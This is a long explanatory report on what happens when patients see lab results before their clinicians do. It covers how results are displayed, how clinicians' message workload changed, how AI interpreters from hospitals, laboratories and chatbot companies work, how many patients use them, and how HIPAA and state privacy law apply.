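The 2014 experiment tested whether people take account of an earlier value. Participants imagined that they had type 2 diabetes, a last A1c of 6.8% and a goal of staying below 7%. They then saw a new result of either 7.1%, barely a change, or 8.4%, a jump that might need attention before the next appointment. The researchers estimated that people with diabetes who had high numeracy and literacy would be 34 percentage points more likely to call their doctor about the 8.4% than about the 7.1%. Those with low scores would be equally likely to call about either result.

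Showing patients their past results doesn't necessarily prevent misreading. In another study in Lustria and colleagues' review, 24 people who had used online results before looked at a graph of potassium levels over time, modeled on a real portal. Eighteen found at least one feature confusing, and only two said they would seek urgent follow-up for an out-of-range value.

### What better displays change

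Most portals show laboratory results as a table of values, units and ranges. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* (Van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues, 2024) found agreement among studies that a number with a reference range is not enough, but less agreement about what to add.

For people with a chronic condition, it may be better to leave the standard range off the display. Scherer and colleagues told 6,766 adults to imagine having diabetes and a goal of keeping their A1c between 6.5 and 7.5%. Half then saw a result of 6.2%, which is above the standard range but below the goal. The researchers varied whether the display also showed the goal. The table gives the share who recognized that 6.2% was below their goal.

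| Range displayed | Participants without diabetes | Participants with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range only | 11% | 14% |
| Standard range and goal range | 47% | 36% |
| Goal range only | 60% | 43% |

Replacing the standard range worked better than adding to it, apparently because people find it hard to ignore a range once they have seen it. Even with the best display, more than half of the participants who really had diabetes got the answer wrong. Scherer and colleagues suggest that years of hearing that their A1c should be lower may have taught them to aim for the standard range. The choice of range made no clear difference when people saw a result of 8.2% in a table, since that result was too high by either range.

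The 2018 experiment on liver enzymes tested a second mark on the number line, labeled "many doctors are not concerned until here". With that mark, the share of participants who would urgently seek care for the mildly raised ALT fell from 56% to 35%. The result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was almost the same, but the mark had little effect for platelet counts. Participants who saw much more extreme values found them about as urgent with the mark as without it.

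Deciding where to put the mark is difficult. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues placed it at 3.0 mg/dL for creatinine and treated 2.2 as near normal. For a patient with long-standing kidney disease, 2.2 may be nothing new. In someone whose last result was 0.9, it would suggest a sudden loss of kidney function, and the mark would be falsely reassuring. The researchers accept that the mark's position should depend on the patient and the medical context, but a portal that uses the same mark for everyone can't make that adjustment.

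Explanations may help patients more than graphics do. In one experiment with 144 older adults, covered in a review by Lustria and colleagues, adding verbal or video explanations helped people understand what cholesterol and diabetes results meant, while graphics made low-risk results seem more serious. Wording also matters, as participants in another study found the phrase "not optimal" alarming.

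Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a result, and the clearest benefit was less alarm about values near the edge of the range. The evidence that a new display helps people notice when they need to act is weaker. *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals* (Fraccaro, Vigo and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 20 kidney transplant patients. Each patient looked at nine sets of 28 mock results and said whether they would call a doctor immediately, arrange an appointment within four weeks or wait for their next appointment in three months. Thirteen of the 20 chose to wait at least once when a kidney specialist would have wanted action. Neither colored bars nor grouping the abnormal values together made a clear difference.

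The patients did worst on the intermediate cases, where they needed further tests within four weeks. They judged only 25 to 30% of these correctly, depending on the display, and most often decided to wait. Eye tracking showed that the patients who never underestimated the need for action looked at fewer things on the screen. Fraccaro and colleagues think these patients probably knew which tests mattered for a transplanted kidney and went straight to them.

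In several of the studies that Lustria and colleagues reviewed, patients asked for things a chart of the numbers can't provide, such as a checkmark showing that their doctor had seen the result or a line about what would happen next. General explanations don't seem to meet that need. When Vanderbilt added patient-friendly educational text to laboratory results, patients sent their clinicians about as many messages as before.

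## What immediate release does to clinicians' workload

Patients sent their clinicians about two and a half times as many portal messages in 2025 as in 2020, and many clinicians blame immediate release for part of the load. Immediate release probably does add work, but the available studies can't show how much. Messages had already risen sharply with the pandemic in March 2020, a year before the federal rule took effect. AI explanations might reduce messages, but no published trial seems to have counted them.

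### How a result becomes a task

Suppose the woman with a potassium of 5.3 messages her doctor on Friday night to ask whether it is serious. A nurse opens the message on Monday morning, before the doctor has read the panel. The nurse can send a holding reply or interrupt the doctor, who has to check the woman's earlier results and medications and decide whether to repeat the test. Then someone has to write to her again. If the portal had held the panel until the doctor reviewed it, one message could have given her both the result and the plan.

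When Vanderbilt patients opened common laboratory results in 2024, they saw them before their clinician did 69% of the time, according to *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025).

Tests ordered together finish at different times. *Communicating blood test results in primary care* cites UK staff who said that passing on one patient's results as they arrived added to their work and stress. With immediate release, a patient may ask about each result separately when the clinician would rather interpret them together.

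Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* found a phone call more efficient than a message for explaining complicated CT or MRI results. But they also said that a written interpretation, with a few follow-up questions from the patient, could replace a visit, so a message isn't always extra work.

### The doubling at Vanderbilt

The claim that immediate release doubled patients' messages comes from a short paper, *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* (Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues, 2021). Vanderbilt stopped delaying adult patients' results on 20 January 2021, before the federal deadline. The study covered types of result that the hospital used to delay by one to 14 days, and counted the messages patients sent within six hours of reading one. The median rose from 77.5 to 146 messages a day. The share of these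 results that patients read before their clinicians did rose from 10.4% to 40.3%.

This count excludes metabolic panels and other tests that the hospital had always released immediately, so it doesn't show that total messages doubled. Later papers from the same group leave out this qualification. In 2025, for example, Steitz and colleagues wrote that messages to clinical teams "have doubled" as a result of the change.

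The period after the change lasted less than three months, and the daily counts varied widely. A quarter of days had fewer than 14 such messages before the change and fewer than 12 after it. The quiet days were probably weekends, which make up more than a quarter of the week, so the increase seems to have come on days that were already busy.

Some of the increase in messages may come from how they were counted. Under the old delays, a patient might hear from the doctor and write back with a question before the result appeared on the portal. Steitz and colleagues would not have counted that message, because the patient had not yet read the result. After January 2021, the patient could send the same question minutes after reading the result, and the researchers would have counted it. They also compared the number of messages rather than the share of results followed by a message, and most of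 the earlier period fell in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted routine care. They did not analyze what the messages were about.

Sensitive results may also generate fewer messages than this study suggests. In their later study of portal logs, Steitz and colleagues found that patients sent a message within 24 hours of reading 16.1% of routine results but only 10.4% of the most sensitive ones. Routine results were also far more common and made up 96% of all results followed by a message, although the study again excluded radiology reports. State laws that delay cancer reports will therefore probably do little to reduce messages.

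### What else changed in those years

The pandemic pushed patients toward portals before most hospitals had changed their release policies. In *Trends in Electronic Health Record Inbox Messaging During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Nath, Williams and colleagues (2021) followed 419 physicians in a New England network from March 2018 to June 2021. Primary care physicians received an average of 1.8 requests for medical advice a day before the pandemic and 3.9 during it. Nearly all of that increase came in a single step in March 2020. They found no significant trend afterward, even in a period that included the first months of the federal rule. Requests to surgeons grew faster after March 2020, but surgeons were also seeing more patients by 2021.

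National figures show a similar jump. *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes data on more than 280,700 physicians. Those in primary care received about 10 requests for advice and 18 patient calls a week at the end of 2019, and 16 requests and 24 calls in March 2020. Calls later stabilized, while messages stayed well above their earlier level.

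If immediate release had a large effect on doctors' inboxes, it should be visible among oncologists, because hospitals had been most reluctant to release their patients' results. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (Holmgren, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records-software data on 15,653 oncologists. The average oncologist received 10.0 messages and forwarded calls from patients a week in 2019 and 13.4 in 2022. After adjusting for visits and type of practice, the researchers estimated that the weekly number was 2.8 above its 2019 level in 2020, 2.6 above in 2021 and 2.7 above in 2022, with no second jump when the federal rule took effect.

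Holmgren and colleagues counted only messages that the oncologist received or dealt with. If nurses answered the additional questions about results, their work would not appear in the count.

Patients have kept sending more messages since. They wrote 2.50 each in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to HealthDay's (2026) report on an analysis of 140 million patient records by Jane Long and colleagues at New York University. The messages did not replace office visits, which rose by 17% per patient over the same period, and total phone calls fell by only 6%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*.

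None of these totals separates questions about test results from requests for refills or for advice about a cough. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It covers 4.7 million messages that Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California sent over five months in 2023. Software labeled the messages by topic, and the most common label was medications, at 32.8%. But Kaiser created labels only for topics that its staff had a set way of handling, and questions about results had no label of their own. More than a fifth of the messages got no label.

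### Older counts of calls and visits

*Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* (Petrovskaya, Karpman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies, five of which dealt with clinicians' workload. It classed one as showing a decrease, two an increase and two mostly no change. All five predate the federal rule. Only two counted calls or visits before and after patients gained access, and the other three relied on clinicians' own reports.

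The supposed decrease in workload comes from a cancer center that began releasing laboratory results immediately. Six months later, more than 70% of the 287 nurses and physicians who responded said their workload had stayed the same or fallen. The number of calls nurses handled each day had not changed, so "no increase" would be a safer description. In one of the studies that found no change, 48 primary care physicians chose when to release each radiology report, so it is weak evidence of what happens when physicians have no choice.

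The other study with actual counts found an increase. In *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* (2016), Pillemer, Anhang Price and colleagues studied 14,441 new portal users at UPMC, a large health system in western Pennsylvania. UPMC released most results automatically after 48 hours unless the physician released them sooner. The researchers compared patients who looked at their results with patients who did not, in the first three months of 2011 and again a year later, after their first results had appeared online.

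The share of patients with at least one office visit rose from 12.0% to 19.8% among those who looked at their results and from 10.5% to 14.6% among those who did not. The difference between the two increases, 7.8 − 4.1 = 3.7 percentage points, is the estimated effect of looking. For phone calls, the same calculation gives 4.6 points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People who develop a new symptom are more likely both to check their results and to see a doctor, so the true effect may be smaller.

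Physicians' involvement seemed to limit the added visits and calls. Among patients whose results were all normal, viewing them was associated with a rise of 3.9 points in visits and 4.9 points in calls when the system released them automatically. When a physician released them, the rises were 1.7 and 2.3 points, and neither was statistically significant. Physicians could attach an interpretation, though UPMC did not require it. The group with physician-released results was less than half as large as the other, so chance may explain part of the difference. Reviewing results within two days also takes physicians' time.

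Some of the additional contacts were worth having. One patient whom Pillemer and colleagues interviewed saw an abnormal Pap result, heard nothing for three days, and contacted her clinician, who apologized and arranged follow-up tests. In another study, reviewed by Lustria and colleagues, patients who used the portal's laboratory feature called and visited more often than matched nonusers but missed fewer appointments.

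### What clinicians say about the burden

Clinicians' own accounts are more negative than most of these counts. Leonard, Zackula and Wilcher surveyed 614 clinicians at the University of Kansas Health System in the summer of 2021 for *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes* (2023). Of these, 70.3% thought it important to speak to patients before the patients saw certain records, most often radiology and laboratory results. One clinician described the time spent on calls and messages as "unmeasured, unmonitored" and unpaid.

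In a survey at Massachusetts General Hospital, most clinicians whom patients had contacted reported an increase in calls after the hospital stopped delaying radiology reports in October 2020. Incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan, often alarmed patients. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, half of the ordering physicians had already changed how they worked, for example by scheduling follow-up appointments closer to the scan. But only 249 of 4,671 clinicians responded to the survey, and those who received more calls had more reason to respond.

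Message counts may also understate the burden on clinicians. In the New England network, daily inbox messages per primary care physician rose by only 2% during the pandemic, from 45 to 46, because other kinds of message became less common. Time in the inbox rose by 16%, to 25 minutes a day, and Nath and colleagues note that this excludes phone calls and time spent reading the patient's record. A question from a worried patient usually takes longer to deal with than an automated notice.

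Staff can dislike immediate release even when it doesn't add to their work. At the cancer center where most staff reported no increase in workload, between 40% and 48% were still uncomfortable with the policy six months after it began.

### Plain-language text on common results

Vanderbilt tried to answer patients' questions before they asked. On 7 August 2024 it began showing explanations with the laboratory results that had led to the most messages. Each explanation described the test, gave a basic interpretation with a graphic of the value against its reference range, and said that the care team would contact the patient if the result was concerning or needed action. Health literacy specialists wrote the explanations with experts in internal medicine, laboratory medicine and clinical informatics.

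Steitz and colleagues analyzed the 829,902 results that 205,139 patients read during 2024. Patients started a new message within 24 hours of a result's release for 17.5% of results before the text appeared and 17.3% afterward.

| Type of test | Results read | Followed by a message, before | Followed by a message, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 314,242 | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel and liver tests | 284,854 | 17.5% | 17.0% |
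| Thyroid tests | 120,280 | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Basic metabolic panel | 59,229 | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Microbial, antibody and PCR tests | 30,611 | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| Urine microalbumin | 20,686 | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| All tests | 829,902 | 17.5% | 17.3% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The weekly total fell by 15, from 2,769 to 2,754, but it ordinarily varied by around 500 from week to week. The total is the number of results followed by a message, so one message sent after a blood count and a metabolic panel arrived together could count twice.

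After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the researchers did find a fall of 0.8 percentage points for tests ordered in primary care (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.2), or about one fewer message for every 125 results. Primary care accounted for 19% of the results, so this fall could account for nearly all of the overall change. Steitz and colleagues suggest that primary care tests are often routine checks by a clinician who knows the patient, and that specialists' tests raise questions too complex for a basic explanation.

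Outside primary care, messages after microbial, antibody and PCR tests rose by 2.1 points. The researchers suspect that a single description could not adequately explain such varied tests and may have confused people. The rise could also be seasonal, since the text was in use from August to December, when respiratory infections increase, and the study had no comparison hospital.

Steitz and colleagues give several reasons why the text may have made so little difference. It may not have answered patients' real questions, or patients may have wanted to hear from a clinician they trusted whatever the text said. The wording also discouraged phone calls, so some patients may have sent a message instead because it seemed less bothersome. If so, the text may have saved some work that doesn't appear in the results, because the study didn't count calls.

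Many of the messages may also have had nothing to do with the result. Patients sent a message within 24 hours of 17.4% of the results they read and 6.8% of those they never opened. If people who read their results had the same 6.8% background rate, only about 10.6 percentage points would be linked to reading them, and even a perfect explanation could not remove the rest. Their background rate is probably higher, because people who read their results tend to use the portal more.

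### Whether AI explanations would reduce messages

Some radiologists hope that AI will answer these questions. In AuntMinnie's *3 ways to ease increased workload from patient access to imaging reports*, Rowe and colleagues propose that nurses, radiology assistants and other staff answer the ones that generative AI tools can't handle adequately. Vanderbilt's text was the same for everyone who had a given type of test. An AI interpreter could plausibly do better because it can respond to the patient's results and answer follow-up questions. Steitz and colleagues recommend testing whether more personalized material would reduce messages.

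That would help patients who write because they don't understand a result, but it would do less for those who want a decision or confirmation that their doctor has seen the result. A scoping review from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found that most patients want to discuss their results with a clinician. An AI interpreter might correctly tell the woman with the potassium of 5.3 that red cells may have burst in the tube and that doctors often repeat the test. She would then have a good reason to message her doctor, who has to order the repeat test.

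Fewer messages could mean that AI interpreters wrongly reassured patients who should have contacted their clinicians. A useful trial would need to count messages, calls and visits, and check whether patients who needed follow-up got it.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, a 2026 study, 131 adults used an AI assistant to look at their own laboratory results in a test version of a portal. About 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again, but the researchers measured usability and satisfaction, not the messages patients sent their clinicians afterward. AI can also draft clinicians' replies to patients, but *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings from this.

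Kaiser Permanente has had more measurable success by changing who answers patients' messages. After its software sorts incoming messages, a regional team of medical assistants, pharmacists, physicians and other staff handles the ones it can. In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that the team resolved 32% of the messages it evaluated, about 1.5 million in five months, before they reached the patient's own doctor. This shifts much of the work to other people instead of removing it, but the team's physicians can order a repeat potassium test.

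## The kinds of AI interpreter and how each works

About one in five US adults use AI chatbots to help them understand lab results. Other patients get an explanation that a model drafted and their clinician edited and sent. Laboratories and patient portals also have their own assistants, and some consumer chatbots can now read a patient's medical records. Many of these products use models from the same few companies. They differ more in what information the model can access, whether a clinician reads the answer before the patient does, and which privacy laws apply.

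| Arrangement | What the model sees | What it may lack | Who checks the answer first | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician-reviewed draft | New and earlier results | Recent visit notes | The clinician who sends it | The message to the patient |
| Laboratory or portal assistant | One laboratory's results, or a health system's record | Medications and diagnoses (laboratories); care elsewhere (both) | Nobody | Varies; Quest's patients can't reopen a chat |
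| Chatbot connected to records | Records and app data the patient has linked | Anything missing or out of date in those records | Nobody | Chat history, until the patient deletes it |
| Result pasted into a chatbot | Whatever the patient enters | Everything else | Nobody | Chat history, until the patient deletes it |

### A result with two flags

Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, had routine blood work in July 2025. That same day, she got a phone alert that her results were online. Her doctor wrote the next day that the tests were fine overall. Miller replied to ask about her raised carbon dioxide and low anion gap, and while she waited, she put the results into Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Her story appears in KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*.

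Her two flags are related. "Carbon dioxide" on a metabolic panel is mostly bicarbonate, which neutralizes acid in the blood. Laboratories usually calculate the anion gap as sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. The article doesn't give Miller's values, but if her sodium was 139 mmol/L, her chloride 105 and her bicarbonate 26, the gap would be 8. A rise in bicarbonate alone to 32 would lower the gap to 2 and produce both flags.

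Vomiting, diuretics and chronic lung disease can all raise bicarbonate, but chloride usually falls when that happens, which keeps the gap about the same. A doctor who saw both flags might therefore suspect a measurement error or a low level of albumin, a blood protein that affects the gap. To explain the result well, an AI interpreter would need Miller's medications, medical history, albumin level and earlier panels.

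### Drafts that a clinician reviews

In a clinician-reviewed draft, a model writes a message for the patient and a clinician decides what to send. Stanford Health Care built its own tool for this. When a laboratory, imaging or pathology result comes back, software in the electronic record passes it to a model, which drafts a comment in plain language. The physician can edit the draft and send it, or ignore it and write something else. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes two early pilots, one with 10 primary care physicians for a month and another with 24 for two months.

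Stanford then invited more of its primary care clinicians to use the tool between January and March 2025. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Stanford chose partly because its drafts resembled clinicians' comments. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that 244 clinicians used the tool at least once and 93 of them completed a survey after four or eight weeks.

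| Survey statement | Respondents who agreed (of 93) |
|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 84.9% |
| I expect to use it in the long term | 82.8% |
| It is useful for laboratory results | 72.0% |
| It makes explanations better | 72.0% |
| It makes me more efficient | 71.0% |
| It is useful for imaging results | 63.4% |
| It is ready for broad use | 53.8% |
| I feel motivated to send comments more often | 41.9% |

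Clinicians who tried the tool once and disliked it had little reason to fill in the survey. The 67 clinicians who said it improved explanations were 72% of respondents but only 27% of everyone who used it.

The median respondent thought the tool saved 1.1 minutes per result. Individual estimates ran from 5.0 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. At the median, a clinician who comments on 20 results a day would save 22 minutes. But Shah and colleagues did not time anyone, and they don't report how often clinicians edited the drafts. Time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients' messages were inconsistent, which gives some reason for caution. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used those drafts and nearly always had to edit them, although many felt less burdened.

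Accuracy drew the most complaints. Of 16 written comments about it, 13 were negative, and one clinician said the drafts left some laboratory values "not addressed or incorrectly addressed". Another used the tool less because patients responded with more questions. Clinicians also asked for drafts that considered recent visit notes. Stanford's earlier tool for answering patients' messages had included the last clinic note and the patient's age and allergies in its prompt, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*.

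With a tool like this, Miller's doctor could have explained both flags in the message that called her tests fine overall, and Miller might not have needed to ask about them. But the drafts sometimes skipped abnormal values, and a doctor who already thought the panel was unremarkable could easily have missed the omission. A clinician also has to review each draft before it reaches the patient, so someone who opens a result on a Friday evening may not get the explanation until Monday.

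Other hospitals can now buy the same kind of system. Epic, the medical records company that makes the MyChart portal, offers an assistant called Art that drafts a note while the clinician reviews a lab or imaging result. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced in September that its clinicians were using Art.

### Assistants that laboratories and portals run

Quest Diagnostics, one of the two largest US laboratory companies, added a chatbot called Quest AI Companion to its patient portal in early 2026. It uses Google's Gemini models. The patient opens a completed result, agrees to the terms, and either picks a suggested question or types one. The chatbot answers immediately, and no clinician reads the answer first.

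Quest Diagnostics (2026) advertises that its assistant analyzes up to five years of data, but the assistant reads at most 20 completed results, according to Quest Diagnostics' *Want a clearer understanding of your lab results?*. A patient who has one test a month would reach that limit in under two years. The assistant also receives the patient's age and sex, but it has no access to medications, diagnoses or procedures, and patients can't upload other records.

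Quest says the assistant is meant to summarize results, explain what a test is for and point out trends. It can also help patients write questions for their doctor. Quest says the assistant can't diagnose a condition or recommend treatment, and tells patients not to start, stop or change treatment because of its answers unless their provider advises it.

Patients can't reopen a Quest chat once it has ended. Quest presents this as a privacy measure and advises patients to copy important answers into their own document. However, its terms allow it to use transcripts to improve the assistant's accuracy and tone, so Quest may have a record of an answer that the patient has lost and the ordering clinician never received.

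Labcorp, Quest's main competitor, launched a similar assistant, built partly on OpenAI's models, in its MyLabcorp app on 20 May 2026. According to Labcorp (2026), it offers personalized explanations and "lifestyle considerations" based on the patient's Labcorp results, but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Labcorp also says on its product page that the app gives no "medical advice or guidance", but it seems hard to discuss a particular person's results and lifestyle without giving some guidance.

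If Quest had tested Miller's blood, the assistant could have checked whether her carbon dioxide had been high before, but it could not have checked her record to see whether she took a diuretic. It would also have missed any earlier tests done at another laboratory.

Assistants inside a health system's portal can have much more context. Epic quotes Reid Health's chief information officer as saying that its patient assistant, Emmie, draws on the last 12 months of test results and the rest of the patient's record. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* describes a conversational version, Ask Emmie, that answers health questions within MyChart. Sutter Health was the first health system to launch it, according to HIT Consultant. Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’* reports that Epic has cited a clinical trial at UC San Diego Health in promoting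 another MyChart feature, which lets patients chat about their test results.

Oracle (2026) made a rival portal generally available in the United States in August. Patients can ask it about test results, diagnoses and treatment options. In January 2026, Amazon's primary care company, One Medical, gave its members an assistant that uses their medical data to answer questions, book appointments and manage medications, according to EMARKETER's *Quest launches Gemini-powered lab insights tool*. One Medical also employs clinicians, so a member who needs a repeat potassium test can book a visit with someone who can order it.

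### Chatbots that read connected records

A consumer chatbot with access to medical records can combine results from several hospitals. OpenAI announced a limited version in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and began releasing it on 23 July to all US adults with a ChatGPT account, including those on the free plan. It is now called Health in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how patients connect their health data to ChatGPT. They first link Apple Health, records from supported hospital systems, One Medical, or Function Health, which sells laboratory tests to consumers. They then review the imported list of conditions and medications and remove outdated entries. They can also add a family history. When a patient asks about a result, ChatGPT requests permission to use the connected data. Patients can approve each request or turn the prompts off.

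OpenAI says it trains its models to explain uncertainty, ask for missing context and recognize when someone may need urgent care. Physicians helped write the tests OpenAI uses to grade such answers and tried the product before release, but no physician checks an individual answer before the patient sees it.

The quality of the records limits the model's explanations. OpenAI warns that a medication list may include drugs the patient no longer takes. If Miller's list included a diuretic she had stopped taking, ChatGPT might wrongly attribute her raised carbon dioxide to it. Quest's assistant has no medication list, so it would not make this mistake.

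During early testing, more than 70% of health conversations in ChatGPT took place outside the separate health section OpenAI had built. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the patient allows it. Microsoft's Copilot Health, which opened a waitlist in March 2026, by contrast keeps health conversations and data apart from the rest of the Copilot assistant. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Copilot Health*, say that it can import records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organizations, and that Microsoft doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

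Microsoft gets those records through HealthEx, a startup that also supplies them to Claude. Anthropic offers the connection to paying US subscribers and says it designed Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to professionals for personal guidance. HealthEx collects the records through the interfaces hospitals provide for patients' apps and through TEFCA, a federal framework for exchanging health data. Claude retrieves only the part of the record it needs, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026).

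Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists separate tools for retrieving laboratory results, medications, conditions and several other kinds of data. If Claude requested Miller's results but not her medications, its answer could leave out a relevant drug that is in her record. Retrieving less data is better for privacy, but it requires the model to predict which data will be relevant.

Google has avoided launching its own "Gemini Health," according to EMARKETER, probably because of the risks of giving medical advice. But Quest uses Google's models to explain test results to patients.

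### Results pasted into a general chatbot

Miller used the simplest arrangement, in which a patient types or pastes the numbers, or uploads a screenshot, and asks what they mean. The chatbot has no other information about the patient unless it comes from an earlier conversation or a saved memory. The developer's general instructions still apply, but the patient sets the task, and "Is this dangerous?" calls for a different answer from "What could cause this, and what should I ask my doctor?"

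*A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes* tested four formats for asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini patient-designed questions about one neuro-oncology visit note. Asking the questions in their standard order worked better than shuffling them, with or without an instruction to take on a persona. The study can't show how much wording matters for a blood test, because it used only one note and only the note's author and one patient scored the answers. All three models are now well out of date.

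Missing facts are probably a bigger problem than wording. Jordan Dale, a physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, asks patients who bring him a chatbot's diagnosis to show him the conversation. He has found that some forgot to give the chatbot their full list of medications (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). Riconda, a genetic counselor, similarly warns that AI tools may lack the context needed to interpret a person's genetic results.

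Claude reported nothing alarming about Miller's panel, and she said she wasn't anxious while she waited for her doctor. After four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages, the doctor repeated the blood work and added a test Miller had suggested, and all the results were normal. Either a measurement error or a temporary change could explain this, so the results don't establish whether Claude's explanation was right.

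The chat stayed in Miller's Claude account, outside her medical record. It may still have affected her care, because she said it helped her organize her questions and do her research. In *More than Decision Support*, a four-week diary study by Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), 25 patients similarly used chatbots to make sense of medical terms, to prepare for talking to clinicians and to negotiate decisions with them. They also turned to chatbots for emotional support.

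### How many patients use AI interpreters

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, and 20% said they use chatbots to help understand lab results. That is more than 50 million people, and over half of the 34% who use chatbots for any of the eight health purposes on Pew's list.

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, got a similar result when it polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Nineteen percent had used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 13% had entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool.

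The immediate release of test results seems to be part of the reason people use AI for health information. Of those who had done so, 28% (about 9% of all adults) said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. A larger share of users, 65%, said a major reason was wanting quick information.

Both polls report shares of all adults, including those who had no tests, so the share among people with a recent result is probably higher. According to a Labcorp press release, 41% of consumers already use AI to interpret lab results, but the release doesn't describe whom the company surveyed. Older people generally have more tests, but only 17% of those aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of people under 30.

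These polls don't separate people who paste in their results from people who connect their records. They also probably miss many people who read AI explanations without knowing it, in search results or in a message from their doctor. Among people who knowingly use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, according to a January 2026 survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

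### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA's privacy rule covers health insurers, most health care providers, and the contractors that handle patients' information for them ("business associates"). Whether it protects a copy of a test result depends on who holds the copy, not on which AI model reads it. HIPAA didn't cover the numbers Miller entered into Claude herself, but it would have covered the same numbers if her doctor had sent them to Claude through a tool like Stanford's.

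Quest and Labcorp are health care providers, so HIPAA covers their assistants, just as it covers a hospital's portal and One Medical's app. HIPAA still lets providers use patients' data for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient each time. Quest promises not to train any large language model on patients' results, and Pennic (2026) reports in *Demystifying the Blood Panel* that Labcorp doesn't allow outside models to be trained on them.

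HIPAA protection ends for records that a hospital sends, at a patient's request, to an app that the patient chose and that isn't run on the hospital's behalf, though the hospital's own copy remains protected. Under HHS guidance, the hospital can't refuse the request just because it distrusts what the app will do with the data, and it isn't responsible for what happens afterward. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) notes that HIPAA does not cover consumer health apps and that OpenAI doesn't describe its product as HIPAA compliant. The new federal rule on free transfers to health apps will probably put more records outside HIPAA.

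HIPAA can apply to some of a company's products and not others. Anthropic sells "HIPAA-ready" products to hospitals and insurers, but that doesn't bring a patient's personal Claude account under the law. A doctor who pasted an identifiable result into a personal account could violate HIPAA, even though the patient is free to do so.

### What protects a result outside HIPAA

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the protection of a patient's data depends largely on what the company promises. OpenAI says it won't use connected medical records, or any conversation that draws on them, to train its foundation models or target ads. Conversations that don't use connected data follow the patient's ordinary training setting. So OpenAI may train on a potassium result pasted into an ordinary chat, unless the patient has turned training off, but it says it won't train on the same result from a linked hospital record.

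When a patient disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but results already quoted in a conversation stay until the patient deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also form memories from health conversations, though not directly from the connected records.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks promises like these, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. Such a record must be able to draw information from multiple sources, and the company must manage it mainly for the individual. Health in ChatGPT appears to fit, since it combines hospital records with data from Apple Health. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general chatbot that receives one pasted result.

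After a breach, the company must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the company must notify the FTC at the same time, and it must tell the news media if 500 or more live in one state. Sharing users' health information without their permission also counts as a breach. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a drug-discount company that had shared such information with advertisers, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The rule is mainly about notification, and it doesn't require a company to collect less data or to delete a result when a patient asks.

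Some state laws add protections. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, requires consent to collect health data beyond what a service needs, and separate consent to share it. Companies need a signed authorization to sell the data. People can have their data deleted, and they can sue companies that violate the law. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue under it. Both laws exempt information that HIPAA already protects.

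Washington's law also covers people who live elsewhere if a company collects their health data in Washington, and it defines collecting to include processing. Because Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington, the law might cover Copilot Health users in other states. California's medical privacy law treats some businesses as health care providers if they offer software designed to hold consumers' medical information. That description fits a chatbot with connected records better than a general one.

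In the EU and the United Kingdom, data protection law applies to both hospitals and consumer apps. It treats health data as a special category, and a consumer chatbot would usually need the patient's explicit consent to process that data.

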